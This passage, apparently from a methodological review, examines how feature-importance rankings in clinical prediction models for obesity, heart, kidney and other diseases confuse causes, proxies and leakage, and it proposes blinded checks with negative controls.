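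Prematurity comes before any childhood weight gain, so reverse causation is not a problem. Confounding still is, because a mother's health and smoking can affect both when her baby is born and the child's later weight. Babies born early often have rapid catch-up growth, which may mediate any effect of prematurity on obesity. Gupta and colleagues cite a meta-analysis on accelerated weight gain, prematurity and childhood obesity. If rapid growth is the route, the practical question is how to feed these babies, which can't be determined from a ranking that includes prematurity.

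### A later model with hand-picked features

The same group later changed how it selected features. *Reliable prediction of childhood obesity using only routinely collected EHRs is possible* (Gupta, Phan and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 36,191 Nemours children up to the age of 10. Clinical experts helped choose 138 diagnoses (including conditions in the family), 84 groups of drugs and 51 measurements. The researchers also added the change in weight-for-length over the first two years of life and an index of neighbourhood opportunity. Gupta told Medscape, a news site for doctors, that the aim was a model using only data already collected at every visit.

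Earlier weight percentiles and weight gain were among the top five features in the new ranking, which again came from attention scores. The top 20 also included elevated blood pressure, acid reflux, developmental delay, an underactive thyroid, asthma, and a family history of hypertension, heart disease or depression. The researchers do not highlight allergic urticaria as a predictor.

The new list looks more sensible, and Gupta and colleagues report that the most influential predictors match important risk factors for obesity. But the experts had chosen the diagnoses for their relevance to obesity, so a good match was almost guaranteed. Several entries also remain ambiguous. High blood pressure is often a consequence of excess weight. Doctors may test the thyroid because a child is heavy, and so find mild problems they would have missed in a thinner child. A family history of hypertension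 may stand in for the parents' weight, which the data did not include.

Using only a child's last weight-for-length before age 2, a model predicted obesity at age 5 with an AUC of 0.71. The full model, using records from the same two years, reached 0.81. The other features therefore add useful information, though some of it is the child's earlier growth. Such information is needed more when predicting obesity at later ages, because 22% of the children who were obese at 3 had a normal weight at the end of infancy, compared with 49% of those who were obese at 10.

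Other teams have reached the same accuracy with different inputs. *Predicting childhood obesity using electronic health records and publicly available data* (2019) also predicted obesity at 5 from data on the first two years of life, and Gupta and colleagues give its AUC as 0.81. They report the same AUC for another model, which used 102 features from children's and mothers' records to predict obesity between ages 2 and 7. The top features therefore depend heavily on what data each team had available.

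Gupta and colleagues also use their ranking to suggest that stressing healthy lifestyles for infants with a strong family history of heart disease "could be an effective intervention based on our model". If family history predicts obesity, it can help doctors choose which families to talk to first, just as QRISK3 helps them choose patients for statins. But the ranking doesn't show whether the talk works, and the group's own 2019 paper notes that decades of research have shown prevention to be difficult. *Predicting childhood obesity using electronic health records and publicly available data* more cautiously proposes that researchers use the predictions to recruit high-risk children for trials of prevention programmes.

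The group has since built its model into software for doctors, which Fayyaz, Gupta and colleagues describe in *An Interoperable Machine Learning Pipeline for Pediatric Obesity Risk Estimation* (2024, published in conference proceedings in 2025). The screen shows a child's past BMI, the model's predictions for the next three years, and a summary of the "top risk factors as determined by the predictive ML model", again based on attention scores. The researchers kept the screen brief because paediatricians are busy, which leaves little room to explain that a listed "risk factor" may be a consequence of the child's weight or a proxy for something else.

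### Adult models that restate the outcome

Studies of adults show the same problem more clearly, because many of them measure the features and the outcome on the same day. *Predicting risk of obesity in overweight adults using interpretable machine learning algorithms* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used a survey of 5,236 Chinese adults who were all overweight or obese. It defined obesity as a BMI of at least 28 and trained seven algorithms to distinguish obese participants from overweight ones. In the best model, waist circumference ranked first and hip circumference second, with female sex and systolic blood pressure also near the top. The AUC was 0.87.

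People with a high BMI usually have large waists and hips, so the model mostly predicts one measure of body size from two others. The researchers had removed total cholesterol and fasting insulin because each was strongly correlated with another input (0.86 and 0.92), but they kept waist measurement, which is close to the outcome. Female sex may rank highly for a related reason. Women tend to have smaller waists than men with the same BMI, so a woman is more likely to have a higher BMI than a man with the same waist size. This would make female sex a positive predictor even if women were no more prone to obesity than men.

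Lin and colleagues present the model as a way to identify risk factors for prevention and to find people likely to develop severe obesity. But nobody followed the participants over time, so the data don't show who later developed it.

In *Age-specific risk factors for the prediction of obesity*, Jeon, Lee and Oh (2023) predicted obesity in 21,100 Korean adults using only blood tests and blood pressure. Triglycerides (a blood fat), the liver enzyme ALT, glycated haemoglobin (a measure of average blood sugar) and uric acid were the most important features across all age and sex groups. Excess fat tends to raise all four, so they are at least as likely to be consequences of obesity as causes. Yet they list their candidate features under the heading "Metabolic factors causing BMI or obesity". They also propose that people could assess their obesity risk from blood tests, although the outcome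 is a BMI above 23, which people can calculate at home from their height and weight.

Jeon and colleagues also list the inputs and accuracy (the share of people classified correctly) of earlier models. These models and the two studies above form a pattern.

| Inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Physical activity | 70% |
| Diet, habits, location and social background | 72% |
| Blood tests and blood pressure (Jeon and colleagues, ages 19–39) | 72% for men, 76% for women |
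| Waist, hips, blood pressure and other features (Lin and colleagues) | 83% |
| Age, height, weight and BMI | 90% |
| Daily activities, meals, height and weight | 97% |

The studies used different populations and definitions of obesity, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, accuracy rises as the inputs come closer to height and weight, from which BMI is calculated. The two models that used exercise, diet and other habits without height and weight were among the least accurate. The most accurate model included daily activities and meals, but also height and weight. Anyone who picks a model for its accuracy and then looks for causes in its ranking is therefore likely to pick one that predicts obesity from the measurements used to define it.

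### Choices that change the list

The Chinese and Korean studies both predicted adults' BMI from measurements taken at about the same time, but they share none of their top four features, mainly because the Korean team left out body measurements. Researchers make many such choices before computing importance scores, and some of these choices determine which features can appear in the ranking.

Excluding people who already have the outcome makes the largest difference. If Gupta and colleagues had trained the model and ranked its features using only children who were not yet obese, the obese/non-obese label would have been the same for every child, and current obesity diagnoses would have largely disappeared from the ranking. BMI percentile would probably have stayed near the top, because a child at the 90th percentile is closer to the threshold than a child at the 50th. Weight would still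 be in the ranking, but the ranking would apply to the children prevention is meant to help.

Measuring features earlier also helps, though early signs of the outcome can remain. A baby who is already gaining weight quickly may have reflux or more frequent visits as a result. Earlier measurement also lowers accuracy. AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.93 when features were measured two years earlier.

Which patients a study includes can add individual features to a ranking or remove them. The 2019 study excluded children with developmental delay, so the diagnosis could hardly have ranked highly. The 2024 study's listed exclusions don't include it, and it appears in the top 20. Readers who compare the two rankings without checking the exclusions might think researchers had discovered a new risk factor.

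*Artificial Intelligence-Based Risk Stratification in Obesity Care* (2026) cites a 2025 review that divides recent work on obesity into predictions from health records, measurements of neighbourhoods from satellite and street-level images, and models that combine genetic data with patients' characteristics. A street image might show parks and fast-food shops, but it also reflects how much money the residents have. Genetic variants have the advantage that obesity cannot change them, but their frequency varies with ancestry, which can be a confounder. According to the 2026 review, such models are likely to feed into coaching software that adjusts the type and intensity of support for each person. Making those adjustments would require knowing which changes help a particular patient, and a prediction from images or genes does not provide this.

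## Checking a ranking against existing medical knowledge

Gupta and colleagues supported their obesity ranking by citing earlier studies that agreed with some of its entries. Other researchers ask doctors to judge a ranking, or compare it with a clinical guideline, an established risk score or the output of a language model. These are all tests of plausibility, which *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, defines as agreement with human expectations. A review of 512 articles on explainable AI, cited in *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024), found that almost 60% contained no evaluation and only 8% contained a qualitative evaluation with experts in the subject.

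*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that prior knowledge is independent of the model, so a ranking can be medically plausible without being faithful to the model. Even a ranking that is both may not identify causes, as with the insulin prescriptions in the Indonesian model.

### Citing earlier papers

The simplest check is to take each highly ranked feature, search for a paper that links it to the disease, and report the match as support. The "Feature validation" section of *Risk prediction for symptomatic ischemic cerebrovascular disease based on ultrasound indicators* works roughly this way. The researchers chose features with a regression method, calculated their SHAP values, and then interpreted the results using clinical knowledge. They describe the features as "rigorously verified", but they already knew which features they had to explain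 when they interpreted them.

Most papers that such a search finds report associations, so they can share the ranking's errors. In the invented example from the section on mathematics, a hidden factor makes the disease twice as common among patients with feature X, although X has no effect. Researchers at ten other hospitals with similar patients would all find a relative risk of about 2, and could publish ten papers calling X a risk factor. A ranking with X at the top would agree with all of them, but removing X would still prevent no disease. Agreement is stronger evidence of causation if the earlier studies measured the suspected confounder or took place somewhere it operates differently.

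Matches between a ranking and medical knowledge are also easy to find in hindsight. Padmanabhan and colleagues' primer uses 1,189 heart patients' records and 11 features as its example, and gives a medical reason for every feature. The reason for chest pain fits patients with or without it, because typical angina is a classic symptom of coronary artery disease, but the disease can also occur with atypical pain or no pain. Their two models ranked chest pain and an electrocardiogram measurement highly, and the primer notes that both are fundamental to evaluating the heart. If the models had ranked the 11 features in the opposite order, the top features would still have had medical reasons.

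### How many random features would match

To interpret a match rate, we need to know how often a randomly chosen feature would match. Let q be the share of all recorded variables for which the same researcher, using the same search method, would find a supporting paper. A random selection of 20 variables would then produce 20q matches on average. The table uses two illustrative values of q.

| q (illustrative) | Expected matches among 20 random variables | Chance of 16 or more matches |
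|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 16 | 63% |

Suppose a paper reports that 16 of its top 20 features have support in the literature. If half of all candidate variables have such support (q = 0.5), the ranking has almost certainly favored documented features. If 80% do (q = 0.8), a random list would do at least as well more often than not. Ten matches out of 20 is what chance would produce on average even if q is 0.5. These probabilities assume that the variables match independently, and related variables would make extreme results more common.

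Research on diet suggests that q can be high. *Is everything we eat associated with cancer?* (2013) searched for recent studies of cancer and each of 50 common ingredients from cookbook recipes, and found at least one study for 40 of them. Of 264 assessments, 191 (72%) concluded that the food was associated with cancer risk. If each assessment independently had a 72% chance of reporting an association, a researcher who looked at three would find at least one association in 98% of cases.

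The associations also differed in direction, with 103 assessments reporting a higher risk and 88 a lower one, so a researcher could often have found support for either direction. Three-quarters of the risk estimates had weak statistical support or none. Only 13 of 36 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, reported a change in risk, and their median relative risk was 0.96, close to no effect. Hospital records contain different variables, so these figures don't give q for a risk model, but they show that a single supporting paper may be weak evidence.

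A gene signature is a set of genes whose activity in a tumour researchers combine into one score. Researchers had often argued that a mechanism found in animals or cell cultures matters in human cancer because its signature predicts patients' survival. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) compared 47 published signatures with random gene sets of the same size, 1,000 for each signature, in 295 patients. Twenty-eight of the 47 were not significantly better than random genes at predicting survival, and 11 were worse than the median random set. Even a signature of how laughter after a meal affects blood cells predicted breast cancer survival.

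Random sets of genes predicted survival because of a confounder, the rate of cell division. Fast-dividing tumours are more dangerous, and the activity of 58% of the measured genes was correlated with an index of cell division. Most random sets therefore carried some information about cell division, and more than 90% of those with over 100 genes predicted survival. After Venet and colleagues adjusted for cell division, almost all the associations with survival disappeared, for both published and random signatures. General illness may be a similar confounder in health records, because sicker patients see doctors more often and accumulate more codes of every kind.

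### Asking doctors

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the Need for Intensive Care in Children With Pneumonia*, compared a ranking of features by SHAP values with doctors' average ratings of the features' importance. They used 8,464 admissions to a hospital in Taiwan and up to 41 features to predict which children would go to intensive care, or die, within 24 hours. Their best model, a random forest, had an AUC of 0.987. The ratings came from three paediatricians, with 5, 10 and more than 20 years of experience, who used a five-point scale.

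Three features appeared in both the doctors' and the model's top tens: cardiovascular disease, neuropsychological disease and lowest systolic blood pressure. Liu and colleagues present this overlap as further validation of the model, but it is about what chance would produce. Two top tens drawn at random from the same 41 features would share 10 × 10 / 41 = 2.4 features on average, and three or more about 46% of the time.

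The doctors put immunodeficiency and solid tumours among their top five, but both had very little importance in the model. Liu and colleagues suggest that doctors treat these children early, which keeps them out of intensive care. That may well be true, but if a match validates the model and a mismatch has a medical explanation, no result can count against the model.

The outcome in this study is also largely a decision by doctors. A feature could rank highly because it makes a child sicker or because the hospital's doctors consider it when deciding whom to transfer. Asking other doctors which features they consider important does not show which explanation is right.

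### Comparing with guidelines and risk scores

Guidelines are a better standard than a literature search, because guideline writers are supposed to weigh all the evidence instead of choosing a paper that fits the ranking. The American guideline that Liu and colleagues cite recommends intensive care for children with pneumonia who need ventilation, have low blood pressure or have low oxygen saturation. The model's top ten included two blood pressure measurements but not lowest oxygen saturation, which was in the doctors' top five. Even a perfect match would have been hard to interpret, because it might only show that the hospital's doctors follow the guideline.

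Researchers also compare new models with established risk scores, but usually by accuracy. Kabir and Munira (2026), in *LLM4CKD*, compared five language models with five screening tools for kidney disease in 284 Bangladeshi adults, 112 of whom had early-stage disease. Balanced accuracy (the average of the share of cases and the share of healthy people classified correctly) ranged from 0.76 to 0.81 for the screening tools and from 0.73 to 0.79 for the language models. This comparison does not test a ranking, because two models can be equally accurate while relying on different features.

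### Language models and knowledge graphs

Kabir and Munira also compared feature rankings from five language models with the SHAP ranking of a small neural network and the risk ratio of each feature. Each language model read a description of a patient and answered whether the patient had kidney disease. These answers include no importance scores, so Kabir and Munira used a substitute model to approximate each language model's feature importance with SHAP. The third column below is the median rank across the language models.

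| Feature | Rank, neural network | Median rank, language models | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 1 | 3 | 4.03 |
| Age 60 or over | 2 | 4 | 3.68 |
| Red blood cells in urine | 3 | 6 | 2.80 |
| Less than 7 hours' sleep | 4 | 8 | 1.75 |
| Obesity | 5 | 4 | 1.47 |
| Male sex | 6 | 7 | 0.77 |
| Diabetes | 7 | 2 | 1.56 |
| Anaemia | 8 | 5 | 1.64 |
| Family history of hypertension | 9 | 9 | 1.08 |

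The neural network's rank correlation with each language model, calculated from the published ranks, ranges from 0.10 to 0.50. Three of the language models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 and Qwen-3) agree much more closely with one another, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.83. The neural network's ranking is close to that of the risk ratios, with a correlation of about 0.85 when features are ordered by strength of association. But the risk ratios appear to come from the same 284 people, so this mostly shows that two analyses of the same data gave similar results.

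Kabir and Munira conclude that the language models emphasise widely recognised risk factors, such as diabetes, while the network emphasises what was predictive in this group. Language models learn from text that includes the medical literature, so checking a ranking against theirs is a faster way to check it against the literature, and is subject to the same confounding. Agreement among the language models adds little evidence, because they learned from much of the same text. The five models were also small and much less capable than the best models of 2026, which might rank the features differently.

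*REACT-LLM* (2025) asks language models to use their internal knowledge to name the causal features for seven clinical outcomes. It aims to find out whether causal features improve the models' predictions. Better predictions would not show that the named features are causes, since features that are not causes can also predict well.

A knowledge graph stores medical facts as links between items, such as a "treats" link from insulin to diabetes. Researchers can check a ranking by looking for a path in the graph from each feature to the disease the model predicts. The result depends on which paths they accept. Insulin treats diabetes and diabetes causes kidney disease, so in a model that predicts kidney disease, insulin passes if any path counts and fails if every link must be labelled "causes". Allowing long paths also makes a match almost automatic. If every item had 50 links, a path of two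 steps could reach up to 2,500 items and one of three steps up to 125,000.

Venet and colleagues also tested 1,890 gene sets that experts had collected from the literature and pathway databases across all fields of biomedicine. Of these, 67% were associated with breast cancer survival at the usual significance threshold, compared with 77% of random gene sets of the same sizes. An association between a curated set and survival was therefore no evidence that the set's mechanism was relevant to breast cancer.

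### Errors that a check can find

A match with existing medical knowledge is poor evidence that a ranking is right, but inspecting the list can reveal that something is wrong. One common fault is data leakage, in which the features contain information that gives away the outcome. For example, in *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management*, Grout, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained models on US records to predict who would develop diabetes, chronic lung disease or hypertension, or have a heart attack, within three years. They calculated SHAP values for 5,000 patients per model and showed the top features to a clinician.

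The list for hypertension included drugs for high blood pressure. Patients already on these drugs had probably been diagnosed, and the researchers had meant to exclude them, but alternative spellings, coding errors and missing drug categories had let some through. After the researchers removed these patients and retrained the model, its AUC fell from 0.924 to 0.922. The drop was small, but part of the earlier score had come from "predicting" a disease that these patients probably already had. A doctor who knew what the drugs were for could see the problem in the list at once, but the AUC alone would not have revealed it.

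Inspection can also expose shortcuts. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays partly from marks specific to each hospital, and another that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of complications. Their risk was lower because they usually receive aggressive care. A doctor would notice that the asthma result looks wrong, and using the model to send asthma patients home would be dangerous.

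Supporters also argue that a sensible ranking helps doctors trust a model. Röber and colleagues interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians, who tended to prefer feature-importance scores to two other kinds of explanation because the scores were quick and intuitive. One clinician called the simplicity almost "not believable". Three of the eight who discussed trust said that trust comes once a device has passed testing and approval, as with laboratory equipment. Röber and colleagues warn that simple explanations can encourage confirmation bias when they match what the user already expects, which is also when a doctor is least likely to look for a fault.

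A list that someone has corrected in this way is no longer independent evidence. Grout and colleagues changed the training and recalculated the SHAP values until the clinician was satisfied, and only then produced the rankings they published. They report in their abstract that the SHAP values showed the models had learned features known to be associated with the diseases. Because they stopped only when the clinician approved, the final lists could hardly have shown anything else.

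### Odd features in good models, sensible features in bad ones

Doctors who judge a model by whether its ranking looks right are judging its face validity. Carriero and colleagues argue that explanations are a poor basis for this judgment, because a model can predict well even when a feature's sign is the opposite of its effect, as with age in their simulation. They still consider auditing and generating hypotheses legitimate uses of explanations, so they do not object to examining the data because of an unexpected entry in the ranking.

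In the asthma example, the model correctly predicted fewer complications for asthma patients under the care they received. Its predictions would be reasonable for a hospital that continues that care, but unsafe for deciding who can do without it. Whether the unexpected link between asthma and fewer complications is a fault depends on what the hospital uses the model for.

An odd entry in a ranking may also come from the importance method. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reports that an explanation that looks unreasonable can reflect an error in either the model or the explanation method, and that inspecting the explanation cannot show which. Either kind of error could have put allergic urticaria third in the obesity ranking.

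A ranking can also mislead when its entries look medically sensible. *The leap to ordinal* describes a model that predicts recovery after brain injury, in which intensive-care doctors' own early prognoses contributed most to the predictions. Doctors had withdrawn life-sustaining treatment from 144 of the 205 patients who died in intensive care, and a poor prognosis directly influences that decision. The prognosis may therefore have helped to cause the deaths it predicted, and a model that included it could encourage more withdrawals. The researchers left doctors' impressions out of their extended set of predictors.

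The top two features in the pneumonia model of Liu and colleagues were lowest pulse rate and peak body temperature, and both may partly reflect how long each child was monitored. Children who went to intensive care had a higher lowest pulse (a median of 136 beats per minute, against 104) and a lower peak temperature (37.6°C, against 38.4°C). The researchers used only measurements from before the transfer, so a child who moved after two hours had two hours of readings, while a child who stayed on the ward could have had 24. The lowest of a few pulse readings tends to be higher than the lowest of many, and the highest of a few temperatures tends to be lower.

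Both differences are in the direction that a shorter measurement period would produce. Severe illness and younger age also raise the pulse, so the measurement period is at most part of the explanation. To the extent that it contributed, the model was detecting that a transfer had already happened, and its AUC was too high. A paediatrician would be unlikely to object to the pulse's place in the ranking, because a fast pulse is expected in a very sick child.

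Counting implausible entries can also mislead when some patients have been removed from the training data. *Data analysis with Shapley values for automatic subject selection in Alzheimer's disease* used SHAP plots to look for biologically implausible relations in models of the disease. It found only a few, and fewer still in models trained on a reduced set of patients. The researchers take this as support for the idea that selecting patients prevents overfitting, but warn that it may also introduce selection bias. Removing patients who don't fit the usual pattern could make a ranking agree better with medical knowledge but make the model less suitable for the patients it will be used on.

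### A stronger check

Researchers could remove many of these weaknesses by writing down what they expect before they train the model. Doctors would list the features that should matter and the direction of each, which prevents them from finding a reason afterwards for whatever ranking appears. The list needs one column for the expected association in these patients and another for the expected effect of changing the feature. For insulin and kidney disease, doctors would write "higher risk" in the association column and "none, or slightly protective" in the effect column. For age in a group of hospital patients, a careful doctor might write "uncertain" in the association column, which answers part of Carriero and colleagues' objection.

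The data should also include negative controls, which are features that researchers are confident do not affect the disease. A column of random numbers shows how high noise can rank. A real variable that shares the disease's confounders is a harder test. In the obesity records, the code for protection against respiratory syncytial virus would be a suitable control because it is a proxy for early illness. If several negative controls rank above established causes, a high position in that ranking is not evidence of an effect.

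The people who judge the features should not know the ranks. Researchers could mix the top 20 with 20 variables drawn at random from the rest, shuffle them, and ask two or more doctors to search for support for all 40 by the same rules. If the doctors found support for 15 of the top 20 and 13 of the random 20, the estimated background rate, q, would be 0.65, and the ranking would have done barely better than chance. If they found support for only 6 of the random 20, the ranking would have picked out documented features at more than twice the background rate. A language model could rate all the variables in a database in the same way to estimate q with little work, provided that doctors checked a sample of its ratings.

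Scoring direction makes the test much harder to pass by luck. Suppose the probability q that a random variable has a supporting paper is 0.8, and that the paper agrees with the model's direction half the time, which is plausible given the nearly even split in the cancer studies. A random variable then passes with probability 0.4. The expected number of matches among 20 falls from 16 to 8, and the chance of 16 or more falls from 63% to about 0.03%. Researchers would have to take the direction from a plot of individual SHAP values and use a separate rule for features such as blood pressure, where very low and very high values can both be dangerous.

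A ranking that passed all these checks would agree with the association column far better than chance. To test it as a list of causes, researchers would have to compare it with the effect column, which doctors should fill in from trials and genetic studies where these exist. Doctors would have to leave that column blank for many variables in a health record.

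## Rankings in other diseases and how far they repeat

Studies of other diseases have produced longer and more varied lists than the childhood obesity models, one of them based on data from nearly four million people. These lists often mix causes, proxies, early signs of disease and signs of treatment, and the importance scores do not show which is which.

### Predicting death from 11,639 features

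In *Combining machine learning and conventional statistical approaches for risk factor discovery* (2021), Madakkatel, Zhou and colleagues searched for predictors of death in UK Biobank, a cohort of British volunteers. Of 502,506 people, 14,421 (2.9%) died over a median of seven years. The researchers trained a gradient boosting model on 11,639 features, 98% of them hospital diagnoses, and kept the 218 that each contributed at least 0.05% of the total mean absolute SHAP. They then removed near-duplicates, which left 193. A model with only these 193 features had an AUC of 0.94, the same as the full model.

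They then tested each feature in a Cox model (a regression for the time until an event), adjusting for age, sex, neighbourhood deprivation, assessment centre and month of birth. After adjustment, 166 features were still associated with death. Another 19 lost their association, including knee pain and arthritis of the knee, which are probably proxies for age. The other eight, among them cheese intake and handedness, showed no clear association even before adjustment. Knee pain had ranked above some cancer diagnoses, presumably because most of the importance of cancer was assigned to other cancer features, such as the number of cancers.

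Madakkatel and colleagues list palliative care among the predictors they expected. Disease already in progress is the best explanation for its rank. People receiving end-of-life care are unlikely to travel to an assessment centre, so many of the palliative care codes probably date from after recruitment. The researchers limited questionnaires and measurements to the first visit but describe no such limit for hospital and cancer records. If they included later records, part of the AUC of 0.94 comes from identifying people who were already dying.

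The 166 surviving features are not established causes either. The Cox models did not adjust for smoking, which could confound many of the associations. Madakkatel and colleagues present their method as a first stage in finding risk factors and state that it cannot establish causal effects.

### Social visits, walking pace and heart disease

Kesar, Baluch and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable absolute risk prediction of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease*, used the same cohort to predict heart attacks, strokes and related diseases within ten years. They followed 464,547 people who had none of these diseases at the start, and 28,561 (6.1%) developed one. Three doctors chose 203 features that contribute to the disease or that people can change. A logistic regression on these features had an AUC of 0.754, compared with 0.725 for QRISK3 and 0.690 for a model with only age and sex. The researchers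 put the features on a common scale and ranked them by the size of their absolute coefficients as a share of the total.

| Rank | Feature | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age | 9.4% |
| 2 | Sex | 4.9% |
| 3 | Systolic blood pressure | 2.8% |
| 4 | Social visits about once a week | 2.8% |
| 5 | Social visits 2–4 times a week | 2.7% |
| 6 | Brisk walking pace | 2.7% |
| 14 | Smoking | 1.8% |
| 15 | Social visits almost daily | 1.8% |

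Social visits fill five of the top 25 places, one for each answer from "almost daily" to "once every few months". Their order does not follow the frequency of the visits, perhaps partly because a standardised coefficient also depends on how many people gave the answer. The position of the whole group is also somewhat arbitrary. If every possible answer has its own column, adding the same amount to all the answers' unstandardised coefficients and subtracting it from the model's constant changes their ranking but not the predictions. The regression's penalty on large coefficients determines this amount, for reasons unrelated to heart disease.

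Kesar and colleagues suggest that visit frequency may indicate mental health. Poor physical health also keeps people at home, so visit frequency is probably mostly a proxy for general health, although isolation may have some direct effect. Early disease probably explains much of walking pace's rank. The researchers excluded people with diagnosed disease, but someone with undiagnosed heart failure or narrowed leg arteries may already walk slowly.

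Smoking, a well-established cause, ranks only 14th, partly because the number of cigarettes smoked per day is a separate entry. Combined, the two would have a share of 3.5%, more than that of systolic blood pressure.

Kesar and colleagues describe their model as actionable and propose linking it to personalised behaviour-change programmes. They write that other studies have shown causal relationships between the model's features and the disease. This is true of smoking and blood pressure, but the model gives no reason to expect that arranging weekly visits would prevent heart attacks.

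### Aortic disease, with prediction and cause kept apart

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronic conditions and aortic disease risk*, studied causes and prediction separately. They followed 455,945 UK Biobank participants, 4,354 of whom developed disease of the aorta, the body's main artery. To study causes, they estimated a hazard ratio (the relative rate of new disease) for each of 42 chronic conditions, repeated the analysis in 512,721 people in the China Kadoorie Biobank, and checked some of the results against genetic data. For prediction, they trained XGBoost on 329 candidate features and kept the ten with the highest gain. This model had an AUC of 0.860 in held-out patients.

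Hypertension was the most influential feature by SHAP. It had a hazard ratio of 3.27 in Britain and 3.11 in China, and the genetic analyses supported it more consistently than any other condition. The best explanation for its rank is that it causes the disease, since high pressure strains the aortic wall. The SHAP ranking adds little to this conclusion, because hypertension could have ranked first even if it were only a marker of damaged arteries.

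Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, was also among the most influential features and had a hazard ratio of 2.51, but the genetic evidence for it was less consistent. Yu and colleagues adjusted each hazard ratio for age, smoking and eight other characteristics, but not for the other chronic conditions. High blood pressure makes atrial fibrillation more likely, so the 2.51 probably includes some of the effect of high blood pressure. Patients with atrial fibrillation also have heart scans, which can reveal an enlarged aorta that would otherwise go unnoticed.

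Yu and colleagues also estimated attributable fractions, the share of cases that would not occur without a given condition. The calculation assumes that the condition is a cause. For aneurysms in the chest, the fractions were 58.9% for hypertension, 47.2% for coronary heart disease and 39.8% for atrial fibrillation, which add up to 146%. Valid fractions can total more than 100% when causes act together, but confounding among the three conditions would also inflate the total.

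### Kidney disease, disability and calcified arteries

Besides insulin, Kresnowati and colleagues found that amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, and furosemide, which removes excess fluid, ranked near the top of the Indonesian kidney model and raised the predicted risk. Both probably rank high because they treat conditions that damage the kidneys or accompany kidney failure. Only 9.7% of the patients had a recorded diagnosis of hypertension, which is very low for people with type 2 diabetes, so amlodipine prescriptions may have been a better record of high blood pressure than the diagnoses. Blood urea nitrogen, another leading predictor, measures waste that the kidneys normally clear, so early kidney disease best explains its rank.

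Lin, Chien and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing healthcare allocation and prevention of disability*, used records from Taiwan of 3,949,716 people aged 65 or over, of whom 433,623 (11%) had a disability that qualified them for long-term care. Age, renal failure, dementia, narrowed or blocked brain arteries and hypertension ranked highest by mean absolute SHAP, and the model had an AUC of 0.867. The researchers suggest using the disease ranking to focus prevention and treatment on the diseases with the most impact.

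Dementia partly overlaps with the outcome, because the official disability score includes cognitive functioning. The ranking also favours common diseases. Renal failure ranks second and paralysis on one side of the body is outside the top ten, although 47% of people with this paralysis were disabled, compared with 26% of those with renal failure, as calculated from the published counts. Only about 1% of the population had this paralysis, whereas 10% had renal failure.

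A Chinese study of 4,465 people aged 35 to 45 shows how hard it can be to interpret even one feature. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, predicted calcium deposits in the heart's arteries, which 206 participants had. Pulse ranked fourth by SHAP, although in the training data the median pulse was 79 in people with deposits and 80 in people without. Sex may explain this. Women usually have a faster pulse than men, and 87% of the people with deposits were men, so a link between a fast pulse and deposits might appear only when the model accounts for sex. Li and colleagues state that their rankings describe the model and do not establish causal effects.

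### Asthma and pneumonia

The pneumonia and asthma case from the previous section dates from the 1990s. Cooper and colleagues (1997), in *An Evaluation of Machine-Learning Methods for Predicting Pneumonia Mortality*, compared models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One method produced readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowered the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) later described the case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

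The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. A neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it could have learned the same rule, and others like it, without anyone noticing.

Caruana and colleagues trained a newer type of model that lets a doctor inspect each feature's contribution and remove it. It also assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. A bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values would not have revealed the problem, because the bars do not show direction and a doctor would expect asthma to matter in pneumonia.

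### Three methods on the same records

Markus, Fridgeirsson and colleagues applied three importance methods to one logistic regression model in *Explaining patient-level prediction models using permutation feature importance and SHAP*. They used Dutch records of 289,082 patients aged 60 or over who had visited a general practitioner, 5,623 of whom (1.9%) died within 90 days. The model had 50 features and an AUC of 0.78. These were the top five features by each method.

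| Rank | Coefficient | Permutation importance | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infected corneal ulcer | Infected corneal ulcer | Vascular disorder of the pelvis |
| 2 | Vascular disorder of the pelvis | Vascular disorder of the pelvis | Infected corneal ulcer |
| 3 | Affective psychosis | Antibiotics for the skin | Affective psychosis |
| 4 | Hypertension | Temozolomide (chemotherapy) | Goserelin (prostate cancer drug) |
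| 5 | Tumour in the chest | Tumour in the chest | Calcium channel blocker |

The three lists contain nine different features, and only two appear in all of them. Any two lists share two or three features, more than the average of 0.5 expected if each list were five features drawn at random from 50. But the rankings differ widely further down. For example, goserelin ranked 4th by SHAP, 27th by permutation and 45th by coefficient.

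Some disagreement is inevitable because the methods measure different things, but Markus and colleagues probably made it worse by measuring permutation importance as the fall in accuracy. A model that predicted survival for every patient would be 98.1% accurate, so shuffling even a useful feature could hardly change that score. They warn readers not to interpret the listed features as risk factors. *Challenges of Estimating Global Feature Importance in Real-World Health Care Data* (2023) also reports disagreement between methods on health records and calls for guidance on how to deal with it.

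*Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compares feature rankings from SHAP, permutation importance and LIME, which explains one prediction at a time by fitting a simple linear model around it. Over 12 features, the rank correlation was −0.46 between SHAP and permutation importance, 0.24 between SHAP and LIME, and 0.15 between permutation importance and LIME. Two of the published p-values don't match their correlations, but none of the three correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero. One feature ranked first by one method and last by another.

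*Machine learning models for risk prediction of diabetic retinopathy* reports correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 between its SHAP ranking and three others, and takes them as evidence that its top features, which include blood type, are stable. Two of the other rankings came from factor analysis and from selecting highly variable features. These methods don't use the outcome in their usual forms, so agreement with them is weak evidence of which features predict retinopathy.

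### Different models and random seeds

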